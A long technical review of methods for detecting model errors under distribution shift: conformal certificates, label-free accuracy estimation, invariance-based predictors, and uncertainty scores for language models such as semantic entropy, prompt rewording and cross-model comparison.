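A conformal threshold can remain fairly reliable when exchangeability fails. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) uses such a threshold to decide which of a model's labels to accept without human checking. When the test images had altered brightness, the error rate among accepted labels stayed fairly close to its target, and the main drawback was that the method accepted fewer usable labels. The test covered one network and one corruption, so it shows only that some shifts do little harm.

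### A certificate that a label will not flip

Kalita and Singh use conformal prediction to certify that a label will survive a set of operators, without running the model on altered copies of the image. They start from the flip inequality, by which an operator can change a label only if the logit margin $\gamma$ is at most $\sqrt2$ times the length of the change in the logits. For an image $x$, let

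$$R(x)=\sqrt2\,\max_k\lVert\Delta_k\rVert$$

where $\Delta_k$ is the change that operator $k$ causes. No operator can flip the label if $\gamma(x)>R(x)$, but computing $R(x)$ takes all the extra runs that the certificate is meant to avoid.

The solution is to compute $R$ only on $n$ calibration images and set the threshold $\hat q$ to the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\beta)\rceil$-th smallest value. The rule certifies a new image if its margin $\gamma(x)$ exceeds $\hat q$. With 1,000 calibration images and $\beta$ at 5%, $\hat q$ is the 951st smallest value. If that value is 6.0, the rule certifies an image with a margin of 7.5 after a single run. It does not certify an image with a margin of 4.0, though that image's label may be stable.

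To see why this works, suppose operator $k$ flips a certified image. Then

$$\hat q<\gamma(x)\le\sqrt2\,\lVert\Delta_k\rVert\le R(x)$$

so $R(x)$ must exceed $\hat q$. If the new image is exchangeable with the calibration images, this has a probability of at most $\beta$. The probability that an image is certified and some operator still flips it is therefore also at most $\beta$.

Kalita and Singh tested the certificate in 84 evaluations of frozen networks on unshifted images.

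| Level ($\beta$) | Images certified | Certified but flipped | Accuracy, certified images | Accuracy, other images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6% | 0.00% | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| 5% | 23.2% | 0.02% | 98.9% | 82.6% |
| 10% | 29.5% | 0.05% | 99.2% | 81.4% |

None of the 84 evaluations violated the guarantee at any level, but in some of them a violation was nearly impossible. The share of images that are both certified and flipped cannot exceed the share certified, and at the 5% level the rule certified an average of only 1.2% of CIFAR-10 images for the convolutional networks. The result is more informative for the transformers on STL-10, where the rule certified 63.5% of images. Kalita and Singh also ran a stricter check on how often $R(x)$ exceeded $\hat q$. In 6 of the 84 evaluations, $R(x)$ exceeded $\hat q$ significantly more often than the guarantee allows, which is close to the roughly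 four expected by chance.

The guarantee also limits flips to 5% of all images, not 5% of certified ones. With 23.2% of images certified, more than a fifth of the certified images could flip without violating the guarantee. In practice, only about 0.1% of them did.

With a threshold set on clean data, the networks certified 0.1% to 3.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images but only 0.02% to 0.8% of corrupted ones, and none of the certified labels on the corrupted images flipped. Certifying fewer images is a fairly safe way to fail, but other shifts won't necessarily have this effect. If a shift makes the logits move further than they did in calibration while margins stay large, certified labels may flip. An engineer can guard against this by recomputing $\hat q$ on images from the new setting, which need no labels because $R$ doesn't depend on the true class.

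Even a valid certificate guarantees only that a prediction is stable, so a stable error with a large margin is certified as easily as a correct answer. Predictions on certified images were more accurate in these tests because large margins usually go with correct answers, and a simple cut-off on the margin would have the same benefit. After a label shift, or when the model relies on a shortcut, the certified answers could include many confident mistakes.

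### When the mix of cases is unknown

If a shift only changes the proportions of familiar groups, it is possible to adjust a conformal threshold without new labels. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, train a second classifier to estimate which group an input comes from. Let $\hat\lambda_k$ be the estimated share of group $k$, $n_k$ its number of calibration examples, and $m_k(q)$ the number of those with scores no higher than $q$. The threshold is the smallest $q$ for which

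$$\sum_k\hat\lambda_k\,\frac{m_k(q)}{n_k+1}\ge1-\alpha$$

In the hospital with equal numbers of easy and hard cases, this raises the threshold until average coverage is back at 95%, perhaps with 99% for easy cases and 91% for hard ones.

One version of the method estimates the shares separately for each input, and another averages them over a batch. The guarantee for the batch version requires only that the group classifier's average estimates are right for every mixture that might occur. A third version needs no group labels. It keeps the calibration examples most similar to the new input and gives the closest ones more weight, but Wang and colleagues support it with experiments rather than a proof.

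The methods were tested on 100 mixtures of 26 ImageNet groups, with a coverage target of 95%. Ordinary conformal prediction fell short on some mixtures. Calibrating for the hardest group always met the target, but with far higher coverage than necessary. Both versions with a group classifier met the target on every mixture, and the version without group labels met it on most.

Wang and colleagues also used the third version to set an alarm for false answers from the language model LLaMA-3-8B on 100 mixtures of trivia questions and mathematics problems. On average, both ordinary calibration and the new method caught roughly the intended share of false answers, but the share varied less between mixtures with the new method. This matters because someone who deploys the alarm in one place gets the result for one mixture, not the average.

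The same approach should work with a disagreement score, since conformal calibration accepts any score. But the approach assumes that the calibration data include every group and that only the mixture of groups changes. This assumption fails if a new scanner produces a kind of image absent from those data.

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that without some assumption of this sort, no number of unlabelled inputs can guarantee useful coverage for each class. Suppose doctors change the definition of a disease, so that the scans look the same but some of the correct labels differ. A method that uses only scans gives the same outputs under both definitions, so its prediction sets must be larger to cover the true labels under both. The result doesn't rule out guarantees under covariate shift or label shift, because each restricts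 what can change.

### Estimating accuracy on a whole batch

An alarm can also apply to a whole batch, showing that a model has become less accurate without identifying which outputs are wrong. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that most methods for this assume that only the inputs have changed and that the same input still has the same probability of each label.

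The simplest estimate of accuracy is the average confidence, which is too high if the model is overconfident. Average thresholded confidence partly corrects for this by using labelled data from before the shift to set a confidence threshold. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of familiar images, and 90% of them have confidence above 0.70. The threshold is then 0.70, and if only 75% of the images in a new batch exceed it, the estimated accuracy is 75%.

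Kalita and Singh applied these methods to corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy estimates from thresholded confidence were off by 4.9 percentage points on average, compared with 9.1 for plain average confidence. When they used the consistency score instead of confidence in the thresholded method, the error rose to 12.4 points.

They also tested an alarm for shift, choosing its threshold on some corruptions and testing it on others. This tests transfer more directly than AUROC does, because the threshold has to carry over to new corruptions. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the true positive and true negative rates, so chance is 0.5. The scores that need a single run did well, with softmax confidence reaching 0.94 and the logit margin 0.91. The two disagreement scores did much worse, with label stability reaching 0.76 and the consistency score 0.72.

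In radar tests, *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) found that average confidence became less accurate as the mix of predicted labels changed. A method that compared the detector's outputs with the label frequencies in the training data was less sensitive to this change, and most of its errors stayed below 0.1. That comparison would presumably be misleading under label shift, when the true label frequencies differ from those in training.

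Another option is to use a second model. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, argue that distribution shift amplifies a model's biases, which makes estimates based only on its own outputs less reliable. They combine the model's predictions with those of a large general-purpose model, then estimate the original model's accuracy from how well it agrees with the combined predictions. They report consistent improvements over existing methods.

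### Why invariance can still track accuracy

Two large studies from 2022 seem to contradict the poor results for consistency. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, compared a network's outputs on an image with those on a copy that they had rotated by a quarter or half turn or converted to grey. Their measure, effective invariance, is

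$$\mathrm{EI}=\begin{cases}\sqrt{p\,p'} & \text{if both predictions are the same class}\\0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $p$ and $p'$ are the top probabilities on the original and the copy. If a network labels both "bear" with confidences of 0.9 and 0.4, the score is 0.6.

Across 150 networks, the correlation between average effective invariance and accuracy was above 0.84, both on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on shifted sets such as sketches and artworks. For each of the six networks tested on differently corrupted test sets, the correlation across those sets was above 0.9.

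Ng, Cho and colleagues (2022) tested more than 3,000 image and text models in *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness*. They made ten altered copies of each input and measured the share of copies that received the most common label among them, which later work calls neighbourhood invariance. The table gives the image results, where $R^2$ is the share of the variation in accuracy that the predictions explain. RandAugment applies randomly chosen changes in colour and geometry.

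| Method | $R^2$ | Mean error in points | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance, RandAugment | 0.892 | 3.97 | 0.750 |
| Invariance, flips and crops | 0.361 | 6.03 | 0.202 |
| Invariance, erased patches | 0.303 | 5.97 | 0.205 |
| Thresholded confidence | 0.629 | 4.38 | 0.542 |

Much of the conflict arises because the studies measured different things. Effective invariance is partly a measure of confidence, since a network that gives the same answer twice with low confidence gets a low score. The consistency score counts changes in confidence but not its level. Deng and colleagues found that including the level of confidence was essential under shift. A plain distance between the two outputs had a correlation of −0.86 with accuracy on ordinary images, but between −0.30 and 0.13 on three shifted sets. Checking only whether the label stayed the same also gave a weaker relationship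 with accuracy on shifted data than effective invariance did. Average confidence alone did poorly too, so combining confidence with invariance seems to help.

Ng and colleagues turned invariance into a predicted accuracy by fitting a line using other models' known accuracy on the same shifted data, which requires labels from that data. Thresholded confidence had labels only from before the shift, so comparing the two on $R^2$ and mean error gives invariance an advantage. Even so, its mean error was only 0.4 points lower. Invariance was clearly better on rank correlation, which is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the fitted line.

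A high correlation between invariance and accuracy doesn't by itself provide an accuracy estimate. Suppose a network's invariance is 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 on three batches, and its accuracy is 90%, 70% and 50%. The correlation is perfect, but anyone who read 0.80 as 80% accuracy would be wrong by 30 points. Learning the true relationship requires labelled batches from after a shift. Kalita and Singh's estimators didn't have these labels, which are usually unavailable when a new shift occurs.

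The choice of operators probably also matters. Quarter turns and RandAugment change an image much more than the six mild operators do, and flips and crops did poorly for Ng and colleagues too. Strong operators make individual alarms worse by changing many correct predictions, but those changes may matter less in an average over thousands of images used to compare models or batches.

Accuracy on clean images is often a simpler guide for choosing between models. Among Kalita and Singh's 13 networks, the ranking by accuracy on clean images almost exactly matched the ranking by accuracy on corrupted ones (rank correlation 0.99), and consistency on clean images added almost no further information. This is compatible with the results of Deng and Ng and their colleagues, who measured invariance on the shifted data rather than before the shift.

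*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still calls neighbourhood invariance a promising way to predict performance on unfamiliar data, but it doesn't test the method again. Data that produce many stable errors, such as the small retinal scans, would be a hard case. A line fitted to everyday photographs, where stable answers are usually correct, would probably overestimate a network's accuracy on those scans. Deng and colleagues also warn that the relationship between invariance and accuracy may differ for networks designed to be invariant to rotation, and they found that networks trained with heavy augmentation departed from it on one especially hard test set.

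## Perturbing prompts to language models

Unlike slightly blurring an image, replacing one word in a prompt can turn it into a different question, so an engineer who perturbs a prompt has to check its meaning rather than its distance from the original. The outputs are also harder to compare, because a language model can word the same answer in many ways, while an image classifier picks from a fixed list of labels. A language model may also answer the same prompt differently each time, because it usually picks each word partly at random.

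### Changing the question and matching the answers

The usual perturbation is a paraphrase, such as "Which author wrote Hamlet?" for "Who wrote Hamlet?" An engineer can also add words that carry no information, such as "Hey so" at the start, or alter the system message, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model. These methods all work on a model available only through a programming interface.

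Many methods group free-form answers by meaning, using a second, smaller model that predicts whether one sentence implies another. Two answers count as equivalent if each implies the other, so "Shakespeare" and "It was William Shakespeare" fall into the same group. Semantic entropy, a widely used score, is the entropy of the groups' shares of the answers. If eight of ten answers name Shakespeare and two name Marlowe, the semantic entropy is 0.50 nats.

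Sorting answers into groups ignores degrees of similarity. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (Walha, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of temperatures described as "extremely high", "somewhat high" and "moderate". Other scores use the similarity between every pair of answers. One, the eigenvalue score, estimates the number of distinct meanings. For four answers, it is 1 if all agree, 2 if they form two separate pairs, and 4 if no two are alike. Partial similarities give values in between.

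### Repeated sampling and rewording

Repeating a prompt measures a different kind of variation than rewording it does. Suppose an engineer writes four versions of a question about the year a bridge opened and samples four answers to each.

| Version | Answers from model A | Answers from model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1912, 1912, 1915, 1915 | 1912, 1912, 1912, 1912 |
| 2 | 1912, 1912, 1915, 1915 | 1912, 1912, 1912, 1912 |
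| 3 | 1912, 1912, 1915, 1915 | 1915, 1915, 1915, 1915 |
| 4 | 1912, 1912, 1915, 1915 | 1915, 1915, 1915, 1915 |

Each model gives each of the two years eight times, so the entropy of the pooled answers is 0.69 for both. Model A's uncertainty shows up when the engineer repeats any single version of the prompt, and rewording it reveals no more. Model B always gives the same answer to the same version, so its uncertainty shows up only when the engineer rewords the prompt.

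A fair test of rewording prompts has to compare it with running the original prompt the same number of times. Vohra and colleagues made this comparison with recoloured images, and recolouring reliably beat repetition in only one of 12 cases. Rewording should also improve on the probabilities the model assigns to its answers, because disagreement between answers to reworded prompts may largely duplicate the information in those probabilities, as it did for image classifiers.

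Researchers label the two kinds of variation in opposite ways. *Inv-Entropy* (Song, Ji and colleagues, 2025) treats variation between rewordings as epistemic and variation between repeats as aleatoric. Walha and colleagues do the reverse. They split the uncertainty much as the entropy formula for several models does, but with different clarifications of the question in place of the models. They count disagreement between the answers to different clarifications as aleatoric, and the uncertainty that remains within each clarification as epistemic. Their example is a question about who has won the most World Series in baseball. If the model always names the same team when asked about teams, and the same player when asked about players, all the uncertainty is aleatoric.

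The two labellings conflict less than they seem to, because a clarification picks one interpretation of a question, but a paraphrase should preserve them all. Answers that differ across clarifications therefore show that the question is ambiguous, while answers that differ across faithful paraphrases show that the model is inconsistent. A language model asked for a paraphrase may produce a clarification instead.

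### SPUQ and Inv-Entropy

SPUQ, short for "sampling with perturbation for uncertainty quantification", is an early method from 2024 that combines rewording with sampling. It has three steps.

1. Create several perturbed versions of the prompt, possibly changing the sampling temperature as well.
2. Sample an answer to each version.
3. Combine the answers into one confidence score, for example by measuring how similar they are.

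In the simplest case, confidence is the share of perturbed prompts that give the original answer, so four out of five gives a confidence of 0.8. The SPUQ paper reports that this kind of method reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by 50% on average. The tested models are now several generations old, and a lower ECE doesn't show that a score is better at separating wrong answers from right ones. ECE may have fallen only because agreement rates are lower than an overconfident model's confidence.

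Song and colleagues give a theoretical reason for perturbing the input. Let $f^\star$ be the correct function and $\hat f$ the model, both with a single number as output, and consider small random changes of size $\sigma$ that leave $f^\star$ unchanged. Then

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}[\hat f]}{\sigma^2}\approx\lVert\nabla\hat f\rVert^2\sin^2\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the gradients of $\hat f$ and $f^\star$. If the correct answer is $x_1$ but the model has learned $x_2$, the gradients are at right angles, and changing $x_2$ alone exposes the mistake. But the formula concerns slopes, not values. A model that outputs $x_1+5$ is always wrong by 5, yet its gradient is correct and the variance is zero. This is a stable error in its simplest form.

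Their score, Inv-Entropy, measures how well similarities between questions match similarities between answers.

1. Ask ChatGPT for nine paraphrases, which with the original makes ten versions, and sample several answers to each.
2. Pick one answer per version and compute the similarity of every pair of questions and every pair of answers.
3. Divide each row of the two similarity tables by its sum, which gives matrices $P_x$ for the questions and $P_y$ for the answers.
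4. Take the diagonal entries $q_i$ of the product $P_yP_x$ and compute $H=-\sum_i q_i\ln q_i$.
5. Repeat with other randomly picked answers and average the results.

Each $q_i$ is the probability of returning to version $i$ after jumping to a version with a similar answer and then to one with similar wording.

The score does not reflect disagreement between answers when its similarity measure treats the versions of the question as perfect paraphrases. Suppose any two different versions have similarity $s$. If all ten answers are identical, $H$ is $\ln 10$, or 2.30. If no two answers are at all alike, $H$ is 3.10 when $s$ is 0.5 and 2.57 when $s$ is 0.8, but when $s$ is 1 it is 2.30, the same as for identical answers.

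This may help explain why more varied perturbations worked better. Song and colleagues also built a search procedure that replaces keywords with synonyms or with broader or narrower terms, deletes words and recombines sentence fragments. Its perturbations gave a higher AUROC than ChatGPT's paraphrases on both models and all three data sets tested. However, replacing "violin" with "instrument" can change the right answer, so some of the extra disagreement between answers may come from asking a different question.

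The table gives failure-detection AUROCs for GPT-3.5-Turbo, a model from 2023, using paraphrases from ChatGPT. The last row shows the highest AUROC among seven existing methods on each data set.

| Method | TriviaQA | SciQ | Natural Questions | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inv-Entropy | 0.788 | 0.740 | 0.703 | 0.780 | 0.695 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.579 | 0.679 | 0.661 | 0.518 | 0.589 |
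| Best existing method | 0.734 | 0.726 | 0.675 | 0.648 | 0.678 |

Inv-Entropy leads on all five benchmarks, but its lead is clearly larger than the reported margins of error (around 0.05) only on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. With only one answer per prompt version, its AUROC on MMLU fell to 0.604, so much of its advantage there came from repeated sampling. The only other model tested was Llama-3.1-8B, from 2024.

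### Paraphrases that remove the signal

Paraphrasing prompts with a language model is convenient but can erase the uncertainty an engineer wants to measure. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Detect Before You Disambiguate* using ambiguous questions, such as when "the team" won "the championship". A language model has to interpret such a question before rewording it, and may insert a particular team and championship. If the paraphrases all share that interpretation, the answers agree and the question looks clear.

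Their alternative is a set of "semantics-blind" perturbations, which follow fixed rules without interpreting the text. In one version, a program replaces a word with a common synonym, expands "who's" to "who is", changes "when" to "at what time" or adds a short opening phrase. Another version uses the model's internal signals to choose which words to change. Both versions pool the answers to the original and altered questions and compute the eigenvalue score from them.

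The table shows how well the score separated ambiguous from clear questions about photographs. The model was Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model from 2025.

| Perturbation | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None, repeated sampling only | 0.644 |
| Free paraphrasing by a language model | 0.637 |
| Words chosen using internal signals | 0.708 |
| Fixed rules, applied by a language model | 0.715 |
| Fixed rules, applied by a program | 0.755 |

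Free paraphrasing did slightly worse than no rewording. It also lowered the average uncertainty on ambiguous questions below the level from repeated sampling. A language model did worse than a program even when both followed the same rules, which supports the explanation that interpreting the question removes some of its ambiguity.

The benefit of semantics-blind perturbation was smaller elsewhere. The better of the two versions averaged 0.63 to 0.64 over four data sets for each of three model families, compared with 0.57 to 0.59 for the best baseline. Perturbation often helped little when a long Wikipedia passage accompanied the question, probably because the passage led the model to the same interpretation every time.

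These results measure how well the detector finds ambiguous questions, not wrong answers, and a model can also answer a clear question wrongly. With Gemma-3-27B, the detector flagged 376 of 540 ambiguous questions about photographs and 46 of 180 clear ones. Of those 46 false alarms, 22 were counting questions, where the answers probably varied because the model could not count the objects reliably. Some of these alarms would be useful in a monitor meant to catch errors.

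Free paraphrasing might help catch errors caused by unusual wording. If a typo or a dialect word causes a wrong answer, a paraphrase in standard English may produce the right one, much as a blur can undo the effect of noise on an image. The engineer would see the disagreement only by comparing the new answers with the original one, not just with one another.

### Rewording after calibration

Rewording can be a distribution shift in its own right. A company might calibrate an alarm on questions written by people, then add a feature that rewrites users' questions before the model receives them. Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, studied such changes in three settings:

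- In the normal setting, all questions have their original wording.
- In the fully reworded setting, a language model paraphrases the training, calibration and test questions.
- In the semi-reworded setting, it paraphrases only the test questions, so the calibration data no longer match.

The experiments used multiple-choice questions with six options and aimed for prediction sets that contain the right option 90% of the time. The table gives averages over five data sets for Qwen3-8B, a model from 2025. The middle row adapts SPUQ by averaging each option's probability over several paraphrases.

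| Score | Coverage, normal | Coverage, fully reworded | Coverage, semi-reworded | Set size, semi-reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wording, raw probabilities | 90.1% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 2.4 |
| Average over paraphrases, raw probabilities | 90.4% | 90.1% | 86.9% | 2.1 |
| Xin and colleagues' method | 92.1% | 90.5% | 93.5% | 1.6 |

Averaging over paraphrases made the raw probabilities less robust. Coverage met the target when the calibration and test questions matched, but fell to between 84.8% and 88.2% on every data set when only the test questions changed. The prediction sets also shrank, from 2.4 options to 2.1, so the averaged probabilities were probably more concentrated. Paraphrases of a question that a language model has already rewritten may be more alike, so averaging them would lower confidence less than it did during calibration.

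Xin and colleagues prove that their scores keep the coverage guarantee in the semi-reworded setting if paraphrasing is "distributionally closed". Let $\mathcal T(\cdot\mid x)$ be the distribution of paraphrases of question $x$. The condition is

$$\mathcal T(\cdot\mid x')=\mathcal T(\cdot\mid x)$$

for every paraphrase $x'$ that the process can generate from $x$. In other words, paraphrasing a paraphrase must give the same mix of questions as paraphrasing the original. Real paraphrasers are unlikely to satisfy this exactly, since a model that makes questions more formal, for example, makes the first copy differ from the original more than the second copy differs from the first.

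The method's good results come mainly from a small network rather than from paraphrasing. The method trains this network on 4,000 labelled questions per data set to predict the right option from the language model's hidden state. In the semi-reworded setting, replacing the raw probabilities with such a network cut the average set from 2.89 options to 1.37 without any paraphrases. When the network had also trained on paraphrases, averaging over six versions of each test question reduced the set only from 1.36 to 1.33.

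Averaging over paraphrases made the prediction sets more stable only with the trained network, where the number of options that entered or left the set after rewording fell from 0.20 to 0.17 per question. With raw probabilities, the number rose from 0.36 to 0.58. An engineer who has only raw probabilities should therefore reword the calibration questions in the same way as the questions in use, or not average at all.

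### Shifts in language, subject and users

Rewording by one language model is a narrow kind of shift. There is better evidence about repeated sampling than about rewording when the language or subject changes. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) tested nine open reasoning models, mostly from 2025, on mathematics and factual questions. It measured self-consistency, the share of repeated answers that match a given answer.

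Taking 100 samples per question takes a lot of compute, so the BASC method learns to predict self-consistency from a single answer. It can train on just two answers per question, without correctness labels. Each pair either matches or doesn't, but pooling many pairs gives an accurate match rate. If 700 of 1,000 pairs with similar scores match, the average self-consistency at that score is about 0.7.

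The table gives ECE when the unlabelled calibration questions came from the test data set and when they came from another one. The mathematics shifts were between GSM8K, a set of school problems, and PolyMath, a multilingual set. The factual question shifts were between three data sets. The last column covers shifts between groups of languages within PolyMath.

| Method | Maths, matched | Maths, shifted | Facts, matched | Facts, shifted | Language, shifted |
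|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 10.2% | 10.1% | 29.3% | 29.0% | 13.5% |
| BASC, from token probabilities | 4.5% | 14.0% | 9.4% | 18.0% | 8.1% |
| BASC, from hidden states | 4.6% | 9.5% | 11.9% | 15.7% | 7.6% |
| Self-consistency, 100 samples | 3.7% | 3.5% | 14.4% | 14.1% | 4.5% |

Self-consistency hardly changes between the matched and shifted columns because it uses no calibration data that could become outdated. This is an advantage over a fitted correction, and a plain agreement rate between rewordings would have it too. But the experiment shifted only the calibration data, so it does not show how self-consistency behaves on questions unlike those the language models were trained on.

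Real users' prompts shift considerably across time and place. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied English prompts that people sent to OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024. They compared sets of prompts with MAUVE, a measure on which values near 0 mean a large shift. MAUVE averaged 0.54 between earlier and later prompts and 0.05 between prompts from different places.

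Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned small models on prompts from one period, user group or place and tested them on prompts from another. A judge model compared these models' answers with those of models fine-tuned on the new setting. The models from the old setting lost 73% of the comparisons on average, and 88% when the user group changed. These percentages are losses to a better-matched model rather than error rates, but they show that a model fine-tuned for one group of users can be a poor choice for another.

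Prompt-perturbation methods lack a comparable test. In their main experiments, Song and colleagues use standard benchmarks without a shift, Chen and colleagues test ambiguity, and Xin and colleagues test rewording by a language model. None of these experiments shows whether disagreement between rewordings still detects errors when the users, the period or the language changes. Success on image corruptions is weak evidence that it does, because that success depended on an operator that partly undid the corruption.

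In *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence from unfamiliar data for a method that needs no sampling. They studied questions that come with a passage containing the answer. They used a small labelled sample to find directions in a model's hidden states that correspond to relying on the passage, understanding it and answering honestly. Combining the three gives an uncertainty score with almost no extra computation. They report that it outperformed sampling-based methods and generalized to other data sets much better than a standard classifier trained on hidden states. The method requires access to those states, and its three features are specific to this task.

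### Errors that survive resampling

Language models also make stable errors. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 further random samples all have the same meaning. This definition covers only resampling, and the paper did not test rewording. A self-consistent error might still change when someone rewords the question, as model B's answers did in the bridge example.

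They counted these errors on science and trivia questions for nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models from 2024, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many or slightly more self-consistent errors. Suppose a small model makes 300 inconsistent and 100 self-consistent errors, and a large one makes 100 of each. A detector that catches 80% of the inconsistent errors and none of the self-consistent ones catches 60% of the small model's errors but only 40% of the large model's.

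Tan and colleagues then tested detectors on the two kinds of error separately. The table gives the range of AUROCs over four models and two data sets. A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled answers to detect errors from a model's hidden states.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
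| Model's own rating of its answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe plus a probe on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from the definition. If all samples have the same meaning, the entropy is zero, so a self-consistent error gets the most trusted score possible. If 80% of correct answers also have zero entropy and the rest have more, the AUROC for detecting these errors is 0.40, counting ties as half. This is below chance because the errors have lower entropy on average than the correct answers.

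In the other rows, answer probabilities and the model's own ratings did much worse on self-consistent errors, even though neither depends on repeated sampling. The probe did worse too but still performed well above chance, so the hidden states contain some information about these errors that sampling doesn't reveal.

### Consistency and correctness

Stable errors are central to a broader criticism of uncertainty scores for language models. In *Position*, which shares three authors with the study of ambiguous questions, Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue that the main methods amount to unsupervised clustering. Semantic entropy groups answers explicitly, and the eigenvalue score does so implicitly. A model's rating of its own answer shows whether the answer lies in a region of hidden states that the model associates with high confidence. Clustering can measure how tightly the answers group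 together, but it uses no facts that would show whether the largest group is right.

The argument applies equally to rewording, which adds new questions but still compares one model's answers with each other. The position paper also shows that different methods assign high uncertainty to different answers. When three scores were each used to select the 10% of questions with the highest uncertainty for Qwen2.5-32B, any two selections had only about 15% to 37% of their questions in common.

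One objection is that an uncertainty score should reflect the model's confidence in its answer, even if the answer is wrong. The paper replies that people use these scores to avoid errors, and that researchers evaluate them against correct answers for the same reason. That reply is convincing when the score is used for monitoring, because a score that accurately reflects high confidence in a false answer doesn't protect a patient from the error. Such a score may still interest someone who studies the model.

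Consistency often tracks correctness well in practice. Across the nine reasoning models that Zollo and colleagues tested, self-consistency over 100 samples detected errors with an average AUROC of 0.836, compared with 0.655 for token probabilities. Their classifier trained on correctness labels reached 0.732, although it used only one answer per question.

The position paper already addresses this defence, arguing that easy cases dominate such averages. The results of Tan and colleagues support this: semantic entropy works well on inconsistent errors but fails on self-consistent ones, and an overall AUROC mixes the two. Checking consistency is therefore a reasonable way to filter out some errors, but agreement alone isn't enough reason to trust an answer when a mistake would be serious.

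Zollo and colleagues give an inequality that shows which part of the problem more sampling can solve. Let $C$ be the stated confidence, $S$ the self-consistency, and $Z$ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then

$$\bigl|\mathbb E[Z\mid C]-C\bigr|\le\bigl|\mathbb E[S\mid C]-C\bigr|+\bigl|\mathbb E[Z-S\mid C]\bigr|$$

The left side is the calibration error at confidence $C$. The first term on the right measures how well $C$ predicts self-consistency, and the second measures how far self-consistency differs from accuracy. More unlabelled answers can shrink only the first term. If a model repeats its answers 95% of the time but is right 75% of the time, a perfect estimate of self-consistency still overstates accuracy by 20 points.

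To expose such failures, the position paper recommends measuring how many errors a score catches when it may flag fewer than 0.1% of correct answers. It also recommends comparing the sizes of conformal prediction sets, arguing that confident errors force the sets to grow. That works only if the errors are common enough. With a coverage target of 90%, if a model makes stable errors on 5% of questions, its prediction sets can omit the correct answers to all of those questions and still be small.

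### Comparing different models

A second model can expose an error that the first one repeats. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues therefore gave one model's answer to a second model and trained another probe on the second model's hidden states. On science questions, adding a probe on Llama3.1-70B raised the AUROC for detecting Qwen2.5-7B's errors from 0.825 with the original probe alone to 0.879.

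Part of this gain probably comes from the larger model's greater knowledge. But Llama3.2-3B, which is smaller than the model it checked, also raised the AUROC to 0.845, while the equally small Qwen2.5-3B raised it only to 0.836. This is modest evidence that using a model from another family helps for reasons other than size. The 9.6% overlap comes from a single pair of models. Tan and colleagues also suggest that common misconceptions in the training data may cause some self-consistent errors, in which case other models could share them.

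The probes need labelled answers and hidden states. *Uncovering Confident Failures*, a 2025 workshop paper, proposes an alternative that needs no training and uses only text. It samples a few answers from each of several models of similar size and compares the similarity among each model's own answers with their similarity to the other models' answers. If the first averages 0.95 and the second 0.30, the gap is 0.65. Adding the gap to the model's own inconsistency predicted correctness better than inconsistency alone, especially on tasks with nearly unique correct answers. A large gap doesn't show which model is wrong, so the method may wrongly flag a capable model's answers when the other models know less.

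Comparing existing models in this way differs from using a deep ensemble, whose members train on the same data. Walha and colleagues consider deep ensembles and Bayesian neural networks computationally infeasible for large language models. The position paper also says that training and running several copies costs too much for most users, but it excludes ensembles from its criticism because they measure disagreement between models.

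Fine-tuning reduces the compute needed to train an ensemble, since an engineer can train several small sets of additional weights on one shared base model. The ensemble still requires access to the weights, which companies often withhold, and several runs per prompt, which add up quickly for agents that take many steps. Its members also share everything the base model learned before fine-tuning, so their answers might differ on material from the fine-tuning data but repeat the same error from earlier training.

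Song, Xin and Chen and their colleagues did not include ensembles of fine-tuned models in their main comparisons, so these comparisons do not show whether rewording a prompt works as well. Ensembles were usually more robust under shift on images, which is a reason to test both methods on a fine-tuned language model before choosing the one that needs less compute.

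## Use as runtime monitors for frontier models, agents and robots

A runtime monitor checks a model's outputs during use and can flag an output, block it or pass it to a person. Even the strongest models need such checks. Artificial Analysis (November 2026), a firm that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed, rather than declining to answer, on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. If a model with this rate answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, it would guess wrongly on about 24 of the other 40 and decline to answer the rest. About 24 of its 84 answers would then be wrong.

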